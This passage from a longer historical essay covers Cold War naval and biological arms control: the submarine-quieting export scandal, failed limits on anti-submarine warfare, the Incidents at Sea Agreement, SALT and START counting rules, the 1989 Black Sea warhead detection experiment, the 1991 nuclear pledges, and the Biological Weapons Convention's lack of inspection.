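The controls had some effect. The Soviet Union went to considerable trouble to get these machines, which suggests that it could not easily make them or buy them elsewhere. But licensing officials in Tokyo and Oslo relied on what the companies told them. The deception came to light after a Japanese man involved in the trade wrote to CoCom in December 1985. By then, all the five-axis machines and at least two of the larger ones were already in place. Norwegian police then found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems since 1974, most of them too simple to matter much.

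Japan and Norway punished the companies severely but late. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives only for supplying parts and software, because the time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

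### Why nobody negotiated a noise limit

A limit on noise would have required inspectors to measure it, and their measurements would have quickly revealed information that helped the other side detect submarines. Every submarine produces its own blend of tones, and American submarines followed Soviet ones to build a library of these tones. The computers of the time could search only a few frequencies at once, so they worked much better when analysts knew which ones to choose. Analysts also needed to know how loud a submarine was to calculate how far away they could hear it, and therefore how many ships they needed to guard a strait.

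In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspection is dangerous because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. With submarine noise, much of the danger comes from the compliance measurement itself. Even an instrument that hid the individual tones and displayed only the total loudness would help an enemy estimate how far away it could detect the submarine.

A closed agreement, checked by each side's own sonar, would not have needed inspectors, but the other difficulties would have remained. The Americans misjudged the *Victor III* even with the best listening equipment in the world. Accusing Moscow of a breach would have required them to reveal how closely they could follow its submarines. A navy could also cheat by running its submarines more noisily in peacetime than in war.

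Outsiders still struggle to establish how loud submarines are. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese report from the early 2000s that rated China's Type 094 missile submarine as quiet as the American *Los Angeles* class. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged the Type 094 easier to detect than the Russian *Akula*, which was roughly comparable to the *Los Angeles*.

The United States and the Soviet Union would not have wanted the same limit on submarine quieting. Each wanted its own missile submarines to be as quiet as possible, and until the 1980s the United States was well ahead and had no reason to bargain away its lead.

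### Proposals to limit the hunt

Some strategists tried to restrain anti-submarine warfare instead, because they worried that a government which feared losing its missile submarines might fire the missiles early. The Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018) describes how, from the 1970s, peace researchers and some military planners proposed sanctuaries, areas of ocean closed to the other side's submarine hunters. Related proposals would have limited trailing, or secretly following a missile submarine on patrol. Jimmy Carter supported sanctuaries after his presidency. He had served on the submarine *K-1* in 1952, when its new passive sonar surprised the crew by detecting another submarine 30 miles away.

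The United States would have given up more than the Soviet Union, because its missile submarines patrolled the open ocean and hardly needed a sanctuary, while its attack submarines were good at trailing Soviet ones. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

The United States came closest to restraint in the early 1970s, when Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then head of the navy, chose to avoid offensive operations in waters where Soviet missile submarines patrolled. The State Department once announced this as American strategy. The Soviets promised nothing in return, and the navy later reversed the policy. By 1986 the declared plan was to attack Soviet missile submarines early in a conventional war, partly to tie down the attack submarines protecting them, according to the Federation of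 American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (1986). Leaving the missile submarines alone would have freed their protectors to attack Western shipping.

Critics of the plan thought it reckless. Its supporters, including a contributor to the journal of the Naval Submarine League, replied that sanctuaries would return the United States to a strategy of mutual destruction, even though its official doctrine was to deny the Soviet Union victory in a nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev's proposals in the late 1980s for zones free of anti-submarine forces also drew suspicion. A 1989 commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, *Gorbachev's Sly Naval Proposals*, criticized them for covering seas important to the United States but leaving out the Sea of Okhotsk, where the Soviet navy operated.

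Verification would have been almost impossible, because a submarine that trails another successfully goes unnoticed. The Soviet navy could have enforced a sanctuary only by finding the American submarines inside it, and if it could have done that reliably, it would have had much less need for an agreement.

After the Cold War, Brooks, an American ambassador and former submarine captain, argued that limits were unnecessary because no sensible planner could count on destroying even a large part of the Russian missile submarine force. This seems to contradict Jeremiah only because Jeremiah was describing the years when most Soviet submarines were loud. The Simons Foundation revived the idea of limits for the Arctic in 2018, and the scholar David Logan has suggested that the United States may have to weigh limits on hunting Chinese missile submarines against the risk of nuclear escalation.

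### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The two navies did agree on how to behave when they could see each other. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft shadowed one another at close quarters, sometimes dangerously. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval officers settled the text in two nine-day sessions, and Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to their practical approach and the lack of publicity. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

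The agreement required ships to stay "well clear" of each other to avoid collisions, without specifying a distance. Commanders also could not manoeuvre in ways that disrupted the other side's formations, and surveillance ships had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, according to Raynova's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016). The agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, and normally required three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger shipping or aircraft. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and delegations from both sides met every year to review them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

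These reviews let the navies complain without starting a political crisis. In 1980, after an incident involving the American landing ship *Harlan County*, a Pentagon legal adviser argued against a response that Moscow might call a breach of the agreement, and said the annual review existed for such complaints. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow to discuss the case, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The Americans declined the more lavish social events because relations were bad that year, but they still held the meeting.

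That is good evidence that the agreement changed how the navies handled incidents, but weaker evidence that it made incidents rarer, since both sides might have grown more careful anyway. The rules did not prevent every deliberate collision. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters. The approach spread, and in 1998 the United States and China agreed to hold regular consultations on military safety at sea.

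The agreement did little to regulate submerged submarines. Its main rule about them required a navy to signal nearby ships when its submarines were exercising in the area. A submarine on patrol did not have to disclose its location, and a duty to stay clear has little effect when neither crew knows the other is there. In 1992 the American submarine *Baton Rouge* and a Russian attack submarine collided near Murmansk. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, even though the two countries are allies.

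### Whether the oceans are becoming transparent

Better sensors could end the contest by making submarines easy to find. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) describes a 2020 study by a team led by Roger Bradbury at the Australian National University, which concluded that the oceans would probably become "transparent" over the next 30 years. *AI, drone ships, new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide* (City St George's, September 2025) predicted that the submarine would remain formidable but "no longer move unseen". DW reports that Chinese researchers are working toward a self-learning network that would scan the ocean in real time, but it is not yet a working system.

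Stefanick argues that the same technologies will do more to protect missile submarines than to expose them, at least for the next 20 years. One reason is false alarms. A search system may have to classify sounds as submarine or noise millions of times an hour. At a million classifications an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 produces ten false contacts an hour. Making the system less sensitive would reduce these but miss more real submarines.

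Movement makes the search harder, because a submarine can slip into water the hunter has already checked. If T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once, the chance of finding a submarine that moves at random is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Reaching a 95% chance of detecting a submarine takes about three times as long as sweeping the area once. A hunter that moves at 10 knots and can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away on either side needs about 113 days to sweep a million square kilometres of sea, and most of a year to reach 95%. If the submarine becomes 20 dB quieter and the detection range falls to one kilometre, reaching 95% takes more than nine years.

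The defender can meanwhile search for the hunter. If the defender's sensors find intruders at a rate a and the hunter finds missile submarines at a rate b, the chance that the defender finds the hunter first is a/(a + b). Tripling the number of sensors near home can therefore raise that chance from one in two to three in four. China and Russia can install and maintain sensors near their own coasts far more easily than the United States can there. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines for the hunt, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

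A hunter could skip the search by waiting outside a port and following a submarine out. But passive sonar mainly shows the direction of a sound, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. It needs to be fast and quieter than its target. American submarines had that advantage in the Cold War and, in Stefanick's view, are very unlikely to regain it. Underwater drones lack the endurance to take over, and they may reveal their position when they communicate.

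*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. That is a long forecast for a technology changing as fast as AI, but there is some reason to doubt a sudden breakthrough. When sound spreads in all directions, software that could pick out a signal 6 dB weaker would double the detection range, whereas 20 dB of quieting cuts it to a tenth.

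The same reasoning is less reassuring for attack submarines, which may have to operate near an enemy's coast and among its sensors. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls China's ongoing expansion of undersea power arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. American submarines sent into China's home waters would have to try to avoid detection there.

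## 1969–2026: limits on nuclear weapons hidden at sea

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited how many missile submarines they had, though no treaty limited how quiet the submarines could be. Submarines were still easiest to count in the shipyard, as they had been between the wars, and satellites could now photograph the yards. The two governments could therefore agree on a number and check it while keeping their submarines' positions secret.

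The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969 and led to a five-year Interim Agreement in May 1972, which counted launchers instead of missiles. A spare missile can sit unseen in a warehouse, but a submarine's launch tubes are built into its hull. Sidney Graybeal, a former American member of the commission that handled complaints about the agreement, explained the choice in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He testified that American planners had turned from missiles to launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor by national technical means.

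### The terms of SALT I

The agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), allowed the United States up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. The United States started with 656 tubes on 41 submarines and the Soviet Union with 740 tubes, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). Each tube above those levels had to replace an older launcher, so to reach its ceiling the United States would have had to scrap 54 old land-based launchers, and the Soviet Union 210 launchers on land or on older submarines.

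Dismantling of the old launchers had to begin when the new submarine started its sea trials, which was roughly when it left the satellites' view and could begin to hide.

American officials had to defend the higher Soviet ceiling in Washington. In *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the office of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, estimated that without a freeze the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years. The United States could not launch a new type before 1978. These projections came from people promoting the agreement, but Soviet yards were in fact building eight or nine submarines a year. The United States accepted the higher ceiling but rejected the justification given by the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, who pointed to British and French missile submarines and to American submarine bases overseas.

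Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded checking. The ban did not require changes to existing construction practices, so the Soviet Union could keep assembling submarines indoors. The American delegation said it cared particularly about submarines that were "fitting out or berthing", when a newly launched hull lies at a quay in the open.

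The use of satellites to check compliance was sensitive. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* records that officials had not yet decided whether to mention satellites in the documents for Congress.

### Watching the shipyards

The Soviet Union built its largest submarines at Severodvinsk, on the White Sea. American analysts could not see into the assembly hall, so they watched the equipment yard outside it. Submarine sections piled up there before workers moved them indoors. When the sections stopped going in, the analysts knew the hall was full and roughly how far construction had progressed. The Space Review's *Hunting Red October* adds that some photographs showed missile tubes and reactor compartments in the open.

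The third *Typhoon*-class submarine was launched in December 1983, but winter clouds covered the yard for months and the Americans did not see it until April 1984. Other agencies had dismissed a photo analyst's warning that the launch was close and had expected it that summer. The late sighting did little harm to the count, because the submarine was still fitting out at the dock. A four-month delay in detection would have mattered far more for a weapon that a state could build in weeks.

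### Whether the two sides kept to the limits

The best early evidence comes from a Soviet failure to dismantle old launchers on time. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 of them to make room for new submarines, and it was late with 41. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it. They predicted that the work would be finished by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement tubes begin sea trials before then. According to a State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed, they met both conditions. The agreement would therefore have delayed any such submarine that was ready for trials that spring.

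The ban on concealment also changed behaviour, mostly around land-based missiles. Soviet concealment increased substantially in 1974. The United States complained, and by early 1975 its analysts saw no further expansion. The Soviet Union objected to the prefabricated shelters, each about 2,700 square feet, that American crews put over missile silos during winter construction. The United States insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but reduced their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

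Aviation Week's *Soviet Submarines Violate Pact* charged that the Soviet Union had 64 missile submarines at sea, two more than the limit. The dispute was partly about the *Hotel* class, an older type. The State Department's 1979 report describes eight compliance questions that the United States had raised with Moscow. None was about exceeding the submarine limit, and only one, about the late dismantling, involved submarines.

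Both navies went on removing old submarines after the agreement expired in 1977. The US Navy laid out pieces of dismantled submarines on docks so that Soviet satellites could see them, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. A declassified CIA briefing note reports that in August 1983 the Soviets began cutting the missile tubes out of a *Yankee*-class submarine at a shipyard near Vladivostok. It was the tenth *Yankee* removed, and its 16 tubes made up for only part of the second *Typhoon*, which had 20.

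The first *Yankee* had entered service in 1967, so the Soviet navy was giving up submarines that were at most 16 years old. It would probably have kept some of them longer without the limit. The wider effect is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) concludes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much. The ceiling of 62 modern submarines allowed the Soviet navy a very large fleet, and the United States never used its right to build three more.

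The restraint lasted until the mid-1980s. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never ratified, limited each side to 1,200 launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. In 1985 the new submarine *Alaska* would have raised the American total to 1,214, so President Ronald Reagan retired an older submarine to stay under the limit. The United States stopped observing SALT II in November 1986, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) noted in reporting the launch of two more Soviet missile submarines.

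### What the ceilings left free

SALT I did not limit how many warheads a submarine missile carried or how accurate it was. During the 1970s the US Navy replaced the Polaris missile with Poseidon on 31 submarines, each with 16 launch tubes. All the warheads of a Polaris fell on one target, but a Poseidon could carry ten or more and aim each at a different one. The replacement raised the number of targets these submarines could attack from 496 to about 4,960 without adding any tubes.

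Submarine missiles also became more accurate. The Trident II, which entered service in 1990, could threaten hardened silos that earlier submarine missiles could not reliably destroy. A navy could therefore stay within the limit on launch tubes and still make its submarines a much greater threat to the other side's land-based missiles.

According to a declassified study released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, negotiators are generally tempted to prefer limits they can verify, even when other properties of a weapon matter more to stability. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern across the Cold War, when most agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor without the other's help. A limit on warheads in 1972 would have required looking inside the missiles, which neither side was ready to accept.

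### From START to the end of New START

The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, but it still did not count most of them directly. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, the parties assigned a number of warheads to each existing type of missile. A submarine with 24 missiles rated at eight warheads each counted as carrying 192 warheads, however many were on board. Inspectors now visited submarine bases too. Bellona (2003) reported that American experts had inspected *Typhoons* in northern Russia, Russian experts had visited the American base at Kings Bay, Georgia, and neither had found a violation.

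New START, signed in 2010, replaced the assumed warhead numbers with actual counts. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side told the other how many warheads every deployed missile carried and gave each missile a unique identifier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They also disclosed each submarine's home base. After almost forty years, the treaties had added warheads to the count but still let submarines keep their patrol positions secret, which they needed to survive.

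Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped the data exchanges, though it said it would stay within the limits. Its last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* (2025) cites an American assessment that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but had not done so on a large scale. American intelligence could therefore still rule out a large violation nearly two years after the data stopped, but not a small one.

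New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its limits if the United States did. Donald Trump instead called for a new and better treaty, and his officials proposed talks that would include China. On 11 February Russia said it would stay within the central limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). This pledge did not include data exchanges or inspections.

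Satellite images still show how many submarines and missile tubes a country has, but not how many warheads the missiles carry. Russia has five *Delta IV* submarines with 16 missiles each, and each missile probably carries four warheads, for a total of 320. Some analysts have speculated that an upgraded version of the missile could carry ten, which would bring the total to 800. The lower figure is more widely accepted, but satellite images cannot confirm it.

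### Cruise missiles that looked alike

Counting did not work at all for nuclear cruise missiles at sea. Cruise missiles are small, pilotless jet aircraft that fly low to their target. The American Tomahawk, which could travel more than 1,000 miles, came in nuclear and conventional versions that looked the same from outside and fitted the same launchers. Any attack submarine or large warship might carry either kind, so Moscow could not have learned the number of nuclear missiles by counting ships or tubes.

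The Soviet Union had proposed a ban in the 1970s. The Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, an American negotiating paper, recommended deleting it. The later SALT II treaty came with a temporary protocol that barred both sides from deploying sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 375 miles, according to a press account in CIA files. The protocol would have limited the US Navy very little, because it would have expired at the end of 1981 and the nuclear Tomahawk was not ready until 1984.

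The Soviet Union could also use cruise missiles to get around the limits on ballistic missile submarines. Between 1982 and 1991, it refitted some *Yankees* to carry 20 to 40 SS-N-21 cruise missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *667AR Yankee Notch*. Submarines whose ballistic missiles had been removed to comply with the limits could therefore return to sea with nuclear missiles that no treaty covered.

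American policy made the two versions of the Tomahawk even harder to tell apart. Since the 1950s the United States had refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. This kept an enemy from singling out the nuclear-armed ships and spared allied governments from explaining them to voters. But in 1985 New Zealand, which had decided to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports, turned away the destroyer *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship carried any. The United States then suspended its security obligations to New Zealand.

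Moscow wanted limits on the missiles and was willing to allow inspections aboard ships. American officials replied that inspections would undermine the policy of neither confirming nor denying whether a ship carried nuclear weapons, and might expose the design of American warheads. Naval representatives added that inspections would not work, because a crew could shield the warheads, hide them below deck or leave them ashore until the inspectors had gone.

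### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet government let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences measure radiation from a warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. They brought seven types of detector. The Soviet side told the scientists that the ship carried a single nuclear warhead, on a cruise missile in the forward outer launcher on the starboard side. Neither the Soviet nor the American government had knowingly let foreigners bring such a precise detector so close to one of its warheads before.

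That detector contained a germanium crystal, which measures the energy of each gamma ray that strikes it. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a plot of the energies shows which materials are present. The Americans put the detector on the launcher, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, and left it for 20 minutes. The plot showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. The scientists judged that the same equipment could probably have identified both from 4 metres away.

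The range is short because gamma rays weaken with distance just as sound does when it spreads in all directions:

signal at distance r = signal at 0.7 m × (0.7 / r)²

At 4 metres the detector receives about 3% of the original signal. At 70 metres it receives less than one ten-thousandth, because the air also absorbs some of the signal. A satellite cannot detect the warhead this way.

Neutrons are easier to detect from a distance because the natural background contains few of them. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes how a Soviet navy helicopter with a neutron detector also found the *Slava*'s warhead. A neutron count can reveal a likely warhead but, unlike a gamma-ray plot, does not identify its materials. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated in *Detecting nuclear warheads* that simple neutron or gamma counters could detect an ordinary unshielded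 warhead from tens of metres away.

The experiment largely eased the worry about secrets, because the gamma-ray measurements showed that the warhead contained nuclear material without revealing the details of its design. It was a much weaker test of whether inspectors could find a hidden warhead, because the missile sat above deck in an unshielded launcher and the scientists knew where to look. Fetter and colleagues proposed X-raying missile canisters, which would reveal either a warhead's dense core or the shielding around it. Inspectors could X-ray a canister in front of them, but this would not help them find a warhead stored in a depot ashore.

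Inspectors would also have had to board attack submarines, where they could have learned about sonar, machinery and weapons unrelated to the agreement. Inspections therefore still involved a trade-off between transparency and security, even after the scientists had shown that measuring a warhead revealed little about it.

### A ceiling of 880 without inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union left sea-launched cruise missiles out of START and dealt with them in separate declarations in July 1991. Each promised to announce every year how many long-range nuclear ones it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and never to deploy more than 880. The declarations were politically binding but did not provide for inspections.

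The ceiling did not constrain American plans, because the US Navy had intended to buy a total of 758 nuclear Tomahawks and had received only about half of them. The declarations served as a confidence-building measure, but neither side could check the figures. Within three months, unilateral pledges had made the ceiling almost irrelevant.

### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove all its tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and bases for naval aircraft. Tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, included the nuclear Tomahawks. Bush also promised to bring home and destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. He asked Moscow to do the same but did not make the American withdrawals depend on its answer.

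Mikhail Gorbachev matched most of this on 5 October. He promised to take tactical weapons off Soviet ships and attack submarines, and to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, confirmed these pledges and added that Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical warheads and half of its air-defence missile warheads. These statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

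The United States withdrew about 500 nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Its ground forces gave up roughly 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. On 2 July 1992 Bush announced that the withdrawals were complete. The announcement made it public that American attack submarines and surface ships normally carried no nuclear weapons, but the navy still would not discuss individual ships.

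The Soviet reductions were probably much larger, but nobody outside Moscow knew how many warheads the Soviets had to begin with. Estimates of their tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to almost 22,000. For Russia's recent arsenal, the Arms Control Association cites a Pentagon estimate of up to 2,000 and an independent estimate of 1,480 in storage. These figures imply a fall of between 83% and 93%, and no treaty achieved a comparable cut in tactical weapons.

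### Reasons to act without a treaty

Much of this would probably have happened anyway. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. Washington wanted them under guard in Russia as soon as possible, and a treaty would have taken years. Gorbachev and Yeltsin also feared losing control of the weapons, and they had little money to maintain the warheads, many of which would soon have needed replacing.

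American tactical nuclear weapons had lost much of their purpose. The army's short-range missiles and artillery shells would have landed mainly on German, Polish or Czech soil, and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July 1991. The US Navy found its tactical nuclear weapons a burden because they took up space, needed special guards and training, and caused trouble in foreign ports. In 1989 it had already decided to retire three older types without asking for Soviet concessions.

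The pledges still affected the timing. Bush's staff prepared his offer in about three weeks, and Gorbachev replied eight days after the speech. Each leader could tell reluctant officers that the other side was giving up weapons too. The pledges also avoided the problem that had blocked talks on cruise missiles, because neither navy had to let inspectors aboard or prove that a particular launcher was empty. Misjudging the other side's honesty also carried limited risk, since both still had thousands of strategic warheads.

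The pledges were also easy to reverse because they were informal. The United States kept its nuclear Tomahawks in storage and could have returned them to submarines until it retired them after 2010.

### Doubts about Russia and a new American missile

In April 2000 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that Russia had taken all tactical weapons off its ships and attack submarines and destroyed a third of its naval tactical warheads. He said that Russia had nearly finished destroying its artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads. Four years later Stephen Rademaker, a senior American arms control official, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments, particularly for its ground forces.

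Without inspections or exchanged data, neither claim is easy to check. Few people question that Russia removed a great many warheads, but there are doubts about how many it kept and where they are. The naval pledge is especially hard to judge today because newer Russian cruise missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, as the Tomahawk once could. Russia has also reversed a withdrawal on land. In 2023 Putin said that Russia had deployed tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, from which Moscow had removed them in 1992.

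The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations tried and failed to negotiate limits on these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. It says an agreement covering every type of warhead would probably need intrusive verification, the same requirement that stopped the talks on cruise missiles in the 1980s.

The United States now plans to put nuclear cruise missiles back at sea. The first Trump administration proposed a new one in 2018 and said it might reconsider if Russia reduced its tactical arsenal and returned to its arms control obligations. Joe Biden tried to cancel the missile in 2022, but Congress kept funding it and ordered the government to have it in service by September 2034. In December 2025 Trump announced a class of battleships that would also carry it.

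Supporters want a weapon that can answer a limited Russian or Chinese nuclear strike without using a missile submarine. Critics warn that an adversary could not tell whether a cruise missile launched from an American submarine carried a nuclear warhead. Deploying the missile would end the American half of the naval pledges after more than forty years, without requiring the United States to withdraw from any treaty.

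## 1969–1992: a biological weapons ban without inspection

In April 1972, a month before signing SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons. Each side could check compliance with SALT I by counting launch tubes in satellite photographs, but the photographs could not show whether a plant made weapons or vaccines, and the biological weapons treaty gave no one the right to inspect. The Soviet Union violated the ban from the start, and the West did not learn how large the violation was until a scientist defected in 1989.

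### Why biological weapons depend on secrecy

Biological weapons use microbes, or toxins that living things produce, to cause disease in people, livestock or crops. The illness appears after a delay, and doctors may take it for a natural outbreak, so an attacker gains time and can deny responsibility. A government that expects an attack can vaccinate its troops, store medicines and issue masks. It can prepare much better if it knows which disease to expect, so the attacker has a strong reason to hide both the weapon's existence and how it works.

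Even an accident can go unnoticed abroad. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, reportedly after a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. *Russia Biological Overview*, a history from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret and that Western intelligence agencies apparently did not know about it.

A state can still try to deter others by revealing that it has such weapons. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, who ran the Soviet armed forces, said in a speech that his country was "fully prepared" to answer gas and germ attacks in kind. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the civilian leadership considered this a gross indiscretion because Soviet propaganda claimed that only capitalist states had such weapons.

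A biological weapons plant is fairly easy to hide because vaccine factories also grow dangerous microbes in bulk and protect their workers from them. In a 1963 estimate quoted in Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), American intelligence analysts found no Soviet factory for biological weapons and no evidence of a stockpile, but warned that existing vaccine plants could supply the agents "in quantity". The Soviet programme was by then 35 years old. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, weapons work was very hard to distinguish from civilian use of the technology.

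### The Geneva Protocol and Nixon's renunciation

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, but governments could still develop and store them. Several also reserved the right to retaliate. The Soviet Union joined in 1928 and declared that its obligations depended on how other parties behaved, which turned the ban into a promise not to strike first. That same year, its military leadership secretly ordered the start of work on biological weapons.

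The Protocol did not prevent the worst biological warfare of the century. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, attacked Chinese towns with disease and experimented on prisoners during its war with China. NTI estimates that the unit responsible caused up to several hundred thousand casualties. The United States and Britain built their own biological weapons programmes during the Second World War.

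In the early 1960s Matthew Meselson, a young Harvard biologist, toured the American laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and asked why the country made biological weapons. His guide said that they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and would lose by showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. Cross and Klotz recount in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* that Meselson later ran into Henry Kissinger at Boston airport. Kissinger, a former colleague who was advising President Richard Nixon, asked, "What shall we do about your thing?" and passed Meselson's papers on to the president.

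The government also conducted its own extensive review. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons unconditionally and destroy its stocks. He added toxins three months later. Defensive research continued. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, says Nixon ended it just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. One official reason was that the weapons were unpredictable. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, let reporters watch, and began turning some laboratories over to cancer research.

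Britain had already ended its biological weapons programme without announcing it, perhaps in the late 1950s, according to lecture slides from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. In July 1969, before Nixon's decision, British diplomats proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Negotiators had until then handled biological and chemical weapons together, but the British expected a chemical weapons ban to take longer. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until 1971, when it worked out a final text with the United States. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975.

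### A definition based on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention banned microbes and toxins according to their purpose, because a laboratory developing a vaccine may need the same microbe as a weapons laboratory. SALT I could instead define what it covered by physical features, such as those of a launch tube, which did not depend on the owner's intent. According to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, the parties promised "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also gave up weapons and equipment designed to deliver these agents for hostile purposes.

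This wording covered agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already applied to genetically engineered microbes when scientists learned to make them in the following years. But it made violations hard to prove. A bomb designed to spread disease would be clear evidence, but a tank of bacteria would be clear evidence only if an investigator could also establish how much the owner needed and why. The Convention set no numerical limits that might have settled the question.

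The Biological Weapons Convention also left more room for cheating than Britain had intended. According to CISSM, the British draft included verification provisions and a ban on weapons research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

Instead of inspections, the convention had a procedure for complaints. The parties agreed to consult one another about problems, and any of them could report a suspected violation to the UN Security Council. According to UNODA, they also promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council started. The Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto such an investigation.

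A complaint also had to include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", according to the text published by Likumi.lv, a Latvian legal database. Such evidence would usually come from spies, defectors or intercepted messages, and showing it to the Council could expose the source. Both the accusing state and the suspected state therefore faced the transparency–security trade-off. Cross and Klotz suggest that this is why governments later dealt with the two best-known violations, by the Soviet Union and South Africa, outside the Convention's procedures.

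### Why negotiators accepted a treaty they could not check

American officials did not believe that Moscow would accept inspectors, and they were probably right. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union was not willing to consider inspections on its territory until 1986 at the earliest. If the United States had insisted on inspection in 1972, there would most likely have been no treaty. James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, called the treaty signed without it a "gentleman's agreement".

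The United States also had little to lose by signing, since it was giving up its biological weapons anyway. If the Soviet Union kept its word, the treaty removed a threat, and if it cheated, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. This reasoning was weak because the Soviet Union also had little to lose by signing. It would benefit from American disarmament whether or not it disarmed, and it risked little by cheating as long as nobody could prove it.

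### The programme behind Biopreparat

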